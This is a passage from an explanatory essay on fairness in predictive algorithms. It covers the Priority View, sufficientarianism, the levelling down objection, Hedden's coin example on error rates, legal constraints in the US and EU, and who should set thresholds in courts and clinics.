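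The Priority View does not specify how much more a benefit matters when it goes to people who are worse off. Parfit borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, about a family with one healthy child and one with a painful disability. The family can move to the city, where the healthy child will have a well-being of 20 and the disabled child 10, or to a suburb, where they will have 25 and 9. The city is better for the disabled child by one point and worse for the healthy child by five, so the parents should choose it only if a point for the disabled child counts more than five times as much.

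In the transport scheme, a much smaller priority would justify an equal split. Black residents' appearances would need only a third more weight, on the grounds that those residents were worse off. But this priority depends on a person's circumstances, not their race, so a homeless White defendant would come before a prosperous Black one. A city that held this view would want to know about poverty and housing, and would use race only if it had nothing better.

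Mittelstadt and colleagues describe another position, sufficientarianism, which holds that inequality is tolerable once everyone has reached an acceptable minimum. Applied to individuals, it might mean that nobody should go to jail for lack of a ride. A budget of $10,000 for 10,000 people is unlikely to achieve that, so the view is more useful for arguing for a larger budget than for dividing this one. A minimum for each group is easier to apply, but choosing it is as much a moral judgment as choosing λ. Guaranteeing each group 40% of the vouchers would reduce appearances by about 5, while guaranteeing 30% would change nothing.

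The remaining position is that everyone should face the same standard. The policy with 730 appearances meets one such standard, because it gives vouchers to the people whose rides produce the most appearances per dollar. A single standard of risk would give them to the people most likely to miss court, however far away they live. If the two groups were equally likely to miss court, this standard would give about half of the vouchers to Black residents, and the city would gain at most 710 appearances. People who agree on a single standard can still disagree about whether living far away should count against someone. The question seldom arises in medical screening, where a scan costs about the same for every patient.

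### The objection to levelling down

In the transport scheme, one group loses so that the other can gain. Equality is harder to defend when nobody gains, as when the imaginary cancer system stopped flagging White patients but found no additional cancers in Black patients. Parfit calls this problem the Levelling Down Objection. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be good in one way, however it happens. It would then be in one way better to blind everyone who can see, even if no blind person benefited.

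Most egalitarians would reply that blinding people is still wrong overall, because they also value well-being. Parfit anticipates this reply and finds it insufficient. The objection is that nothing about such a change is good, while egalitarians have to say that something is. Parfit (2012) adds that a theory can reach the right overall verdict and still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better.

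In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin accepts the uncomfortable conclusion that a world where everyone is blind would lack the unfairness of some people being blind through no fault of their own. Temkin does not think anyone should create such a world: "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some."

According to Temkin, the objection is persuasive because of an assumption he calls the Slogan: one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect if it is worse for nobody. Many people reject the Slogan in other cases. They think it is unjust for vicious criminals to lead wonderful lives, even if punishing them would help nobody. Temkin argues that believers in the Priority View also depart from the thinking behind the Slogan. They hold that a benefit does more good when it goes to someone worse off, even though that person gains no more from it than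 anyone else would.

Temkin shows that the Slogan is not obviously true, but it doesn't follow that equal error rates have a value of their own. The belief that criminals should not flourish is based on what they deserve, and a White patient whose tumour goes undetected has done nothing to deserve it. An egalitarian has to explain separately why that patient's loss makes the world fairer. Even then, Temkin's view gives little support to levelling down in a hospital, because the value of equality would have to outweigh ten missed cancers.

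Parfit also describes egalitarians who avoid the objection because they regard inequality as unjust when people are responsible for it, rather than bad wherever it occurs. They can hold that people who are worse off have a claim to be raised up, but not to have others brought down. On this view, Black patients could demand a better cancer model, but nobody would have a reason to make the existing one worse for White patients.

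But such a view may not cover inequality that nobody caused. Parfit imagines someone about to share out goods equally when a gust of wind scatters them unequally. Some egalitarians of this kind would see no reason to correct the result. A model that misses more disease in women because breast tissue obscures the X-ray resembles this case, whereas somebody is responsible if it misses more in Black patients because the developer collected few of their records.

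Other egalitarians care mainly about whether people can live together as equals. Levelling down often fails by that standard as well. Mittelstadt and colleagues recount how Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than let Black and White residents share them. Everyone was equally without a pool, but the closure expressed contempt for Black residents. (The Supreme Court upheld it in 1971.)

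Mittelstadt and colleagues allow some exceptions. One is when a group has an entrenched advantage in competing for something scarce. Many American colleges spend far more on prestigious men's sports teams than on women's teams and could not afford to spend that much on everyone, so equality may require cutting the men's budgets. Another is protest, as when Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry. A developer could similarly weaken a model for the group it serves best, to give customers a reason to demand one that works for everybody.

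These exceptions rarely fit medical software. Finding one patient's cancer does not usually prevent a doctor from finding another's, so there is no competitive advantage to remove. A protest also does more harm in a hospital, because some patients whose diagnosis came late would die, whereas the couples in Oregon could marry later.

### Whether unequal error rates are unfair in themselves

Some philosophers doubt that equal error rates have much to do with fairness. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) examines eleven statistical criteria, including equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and equal PPVs, and argues that a perfectly fair algorithm could violate all of them except calibration, even when two groups have the same base rate. Robert Long has also argued against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

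Hedden's argument relies on an example about coins, given here with simplified numbers. A lottery sends 60 people to each of two rooms. Everyone gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and an algorithm predicts heads if that chance is above 50%.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 30 with an 80% chance, 30 with a 20% chance | 30 with a 60% chance, 30 with a 40% chance |
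| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Expected false positive rate | 20% (6 of 30) | 40% (12 of 30) |
| Expected false negative rate | 20% (6 of 30) | 40% (12 of 30) |
| Expected PPV | 80% | 60% |

The algorithm treats every coin the same way, and nobody could make better predictions. Its error rate is higher in room B only because the coins there are harder to predict. This is infra-marginality without the history that complicates real cases, and people in room B seem to have no grounds for complaint. Hedden concludes that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness but are not unfair in themselves.

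According to a reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, equal error rates are indeed not necessary for every fair system, but the example does not apply to most systems in use today, and some of the criteria might be necessary for some of those systems.

Unlike real people, the coins have accurate labels. Suppose room B has the same coins as room A, but carelessly labelled. Of the 30 coins labelled 60%, 20 really have an 80% chance of heads and 10 have a 20% chance. Of the 30 labelled 40%, 10 have an 80% chance and 20 have a 20% chance. The labels are still calibrated, because about 18 of the 30 coins labelled 60% will land heads. The error rates are still 40%. But the algorithm now predicts heads for 10 coins with a 20% chance, when in room A it would have predicted tails for them. The people those coins represent have a reasonable complaint, even though only the description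 of the coins has changed in the table.

A defender of equal error rates can use this to improve the criterion. They could count a prediction as wrong when the person's true chance is on the other side of the threshold, rather than whenever the coin lands the other way. The algorithm then makes no errors in either of the original rooms. In the carelessly labelled room, it wrongly flags 10 of the 30 people with a low chance, or 33%, compared with none in room A. Hedden's example is not a counterexample to this version of the criterion, which also expresses a plausible idea about justice, that a low-risk defendant in one group should be no more likely to go to jail than a low-risk defendant in another.

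Nobody knows a defendant's true risk, which is a problem for both the revised criterion and the measure of infra-marginality that Biswas and colleagues proposed. Ordinary error rates are easy to measure, but they can't distinguish defendants whose behaviour is hard to predict from defendants who were assessed carelessly. A gap in those rates is a reason to look for better information about the group with more errors, and only that search can show whether its members were assessed carelessly.

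Hedden also discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) to compare the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate between groups. A large difference might mean that an institution worries more about one type of mistake for one of the groups. Hellman regards this as possible evidence of unfairness, not proof, and the screening programme with 700 places shows why. With a single threshold, the ratio was about 2.0 in group A and 0.3 in group B, although the programme weighed false positives against missed cases in the same way for everyone.

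Even if Hedden is right, the argument is mainly about predictions, and Hedden acknowledges that fair predictions can be used to make unfair decisions. Suppose guards jailed everyone whose coin they expected to land heads. In room A, 6 of the 60 people would go to jail although their coins would have landed tails, and in room B, 12 would. The algorithm would be equally fair in both rooms, but its uncertainty would harm people in room B more. That could be a reason to compensate them, or to do something less harmful than jailing them.

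### Why courts and clinics may need different answers

In court, false positives and false negatives usually harm different people. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* points out that a false positive is bad for an offender while a false negative is good. The harm from a false negative falls on any victim of a later crime. In medicine, both kinds of error usually harm the patient, who either has an unnecessary scan or goes without treatment. A doctor with enough scans for everyone can choose the threshold that is best for the patient, and moving it to equalise error rates between groups would make the patient worse off.

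A court cannot choose a threshold that is best for both the defendant and everyone else. Detaining people on the basis of risk sends some harmless people to jail to make others safer, and how this burden is divided between groups is a matter of fairness. Error rates therefore matter morally in court in a way they often do not in a clinic, even if unequal rates are not unfair in themselves.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* covers both comparative complaints, about being treated worse than others, and non-comparative complaints, about being treated badly regardless of how others are treated. A harmless Black defendant in jail can make both, because a harmless white defendant would have been less likely to be jailed and because he should not be in jail at all. Jailing more harmless white defendants would answer only the comparative complaint. Governments do sometimes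 respond this way. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that after Britain's House of Lords ruled in 2004 against a law that let the authorities detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial, the government extended its powers to British suspects too.

Clinics face a harder choice when treatment is scarce. Moving one patient up the waiting list for a kidney moves another down, so clinics have to weigh the patients' claims against each other, much as the city does with its vouchers.

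In *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025) offer guidance for clinical models, using as an example one that warns of circulatory failure in intensive care patients in Bern. Developers can aim to narrow the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, or to make results as good as possible for the worst-served group. The researchers prefer the second aim if that group is large or especially likely to suffer serious harm from the model's mistakes. They also consider false alarms more acceptable than missed cases when a dangerous condition needs immediate treatment.

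They also suggest that if a hospital will see very few patients from the worst-served group, correcting the model may do more harm than good by making it less accurate overall. In that case the hospital should document the problem and restrict the model's use. This makes sense if the correction would harm many other patients. But it also makes a patient's claim to a better model depend on how many similar patients the hospital treats. On the Priority View, a missed diagnosis matters just as much when the patient belongs to a small group, although enough smaller harms to others could outweigh it.

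The cause of a difference in risk can also affect what an institution owes people. Parfit quotes the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that natural differences are neither just nor unjust, but that the way institutions deal with them can be either. A state that segregated a neighbourhood, neglected its schools and then jails its residents for being high-risk is responding to a difference that it helped create. Hospitals more often inherit differences they did not create. There are exceptions, such as the delays that the old kidney equation caused. Credits for lost waiting time were a direct remedy for those delays.

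The state's responsibility does not automatically justify a higher detention threshold for the group it has wronged. The burden would fall on the victims of any extra crime, many of whom would have suffered the same neglect. Spending on housing, schools or supervised release would place more of the burden on the state. But a court can adopt a higher threshold immediately, whereas better schools take years to affect anyone's risk.

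### What the law permits

In the United States, the Equal Protection Clause restricts how public bodies such as courts and county hospitals can treat different groups. A public body that classifies people by race must show that this is necessary for a compelling purpose, a standard that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues call "notoriously difficult to satisfy". A court that set separate detention thresholds for Black and white defendants would probably fail to meet it. Classifications by sex face a less demanding test, so separate thresholds for men and women are more likely to be upheld.

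Under the Constitution, it is much safer for a court to use a single threshold that leaves a racial gap in error rates than to close the gap with separate thresholds. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a policy that affects racial groups differently violates the Equal Protection Clause only if somebody intended to discriminate.

A city has more options with ride vouchers. It could give them to the people most likely to miss court, regardless of how far away they live, or set aside money for neighbourhoods with poor public transport. Either policy could give more vouchers to Black residents without classifying anyone by race, although opponents might still argue that race was the real reason.

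Equal protection law offers little defence against levelling down. In *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), a case about pension benefits for husbands and wives, the Supreme Court reasoned that a government can remedy unequal treatment either by extending a benefit to the excluded group or by withdrawing it from the favoured one. In *Cazares v. Barber*, a student sued and won after her school kept her out of the National Honor Society because of her pregnancy and living situation. The school district responded by leaving the programme, so no student could join.

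American hospitals must also follow a 2024 federal rule, 45 CFR 92.210. It forbids healthcare providers that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through tools that support decisions about patient care. Since May 1, 2025, these providers have also had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination.

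The rule does not ban race as an input or require equal error rates, so it leaves open most of the choices described here. Providers have to look only for tools that use the listed characteristics as inputs, although the general ban also covers tools that do not. Searching for race among the inputs would not reveal a fault like the one Obermeyer and colleagues found in the commercial tool that predicted costs.

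The European Union's Race Equality Directive of 2000, which covers healthcare, forbids treating people less favourably because of their racial or ethnic origin. It also forbids neutral rules that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A hospital could therefore have to justify using a single threshold if it harmed one ethnic group more than others. The hospital might be able to do so if the gap between groups reflects real differences in risk (infra-marginality), but its case would be weaker if better data or a different outcome measure could close the gap.

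Separate thresholds for ethnic groups are risky under the same directive, because they treat people differently on the basis of ethnicity. But the directive lets member states take special measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin, which gives them more room than American public bodies have. Mittelstadt and colleagues think levelling down is also harder to defend in the EU, where the law is meant more to improve people's opportunities in practice than to treat everyone identically.

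### Who should decide

The people who build a model usually make these choices by default. Hoche and colleagues think developers, advised by clinicians, should decide which gaps to correct and what the correction should aim for. Developers know which changes are technically possible, but they rarely suffer from the model's errors, and their training gives them no special authority to decide how many missed diagnoses to accept for the sake of equality.

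The public can have a say in these choices. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues described a transport scheme like the one above to 144 Americans, chosen to match the population by sex, age and ethnicity, and asked how they would distribute the vouchers. Only 19% chose the option that got the most people to court. The most common choice was to give half of the vouchers to Black residents, but many people wanted to give them more, so the average share was 55%. In another of their surveys, of 136 people, Democrats and Republicans both favoured a share of about half on average. Democrats more often favoured more than half, but opinions varied widely within both parties.

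These results count against any rule based only on the total. They are much weaker evidence of how much people would give up for equality, because this scheme required giving up few appearances. Someone who would give up 20 of 730 appearances might not give up 200, or accept the same proportion of missed cancers. The surveys also sampled the general public, most of whom don't have court dates. And a majority can vote to put the losses on a minority, so a popular choice is not necessarily fair. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues treat such surveys as one input into a decision.

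People close to a tool can also point out harms its developers have overlooked. In *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI. Of these, 90% compared groups defined by demographic characteristics, mostly sex, race and age. Only 19% used social or economic characteristics such as income or insurance, and 14% used clinical ones.

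The researchers then interviewed 28 people, including 11 patients, about three tools that Stanford's hospitals were considering. One aimed to reduce unnecessary laboratory tests, another to detect a rare heart condition, and the third to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. The researchers asked whether some patients or clinicians were more likely to be harmed than others, and used the answers to identify 11 groups at risk, most of them defined by illness or social circumstances. A developer could equalise every error rate by race and sex without checking the error rates for these groups.

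Interviews with 28 people at one institution cannot show how often such harms occur, and they don't settle whose losses should count for more. Such interviews are more useful at the beginning, when a hospital can still change which groups it measures. The final choice belongs with a body that the people affected can hold to account, such as a hospital board or an elected county government. For them to do so, the body has to publish what each group would gain and lose under the option it chose and those it rejected.
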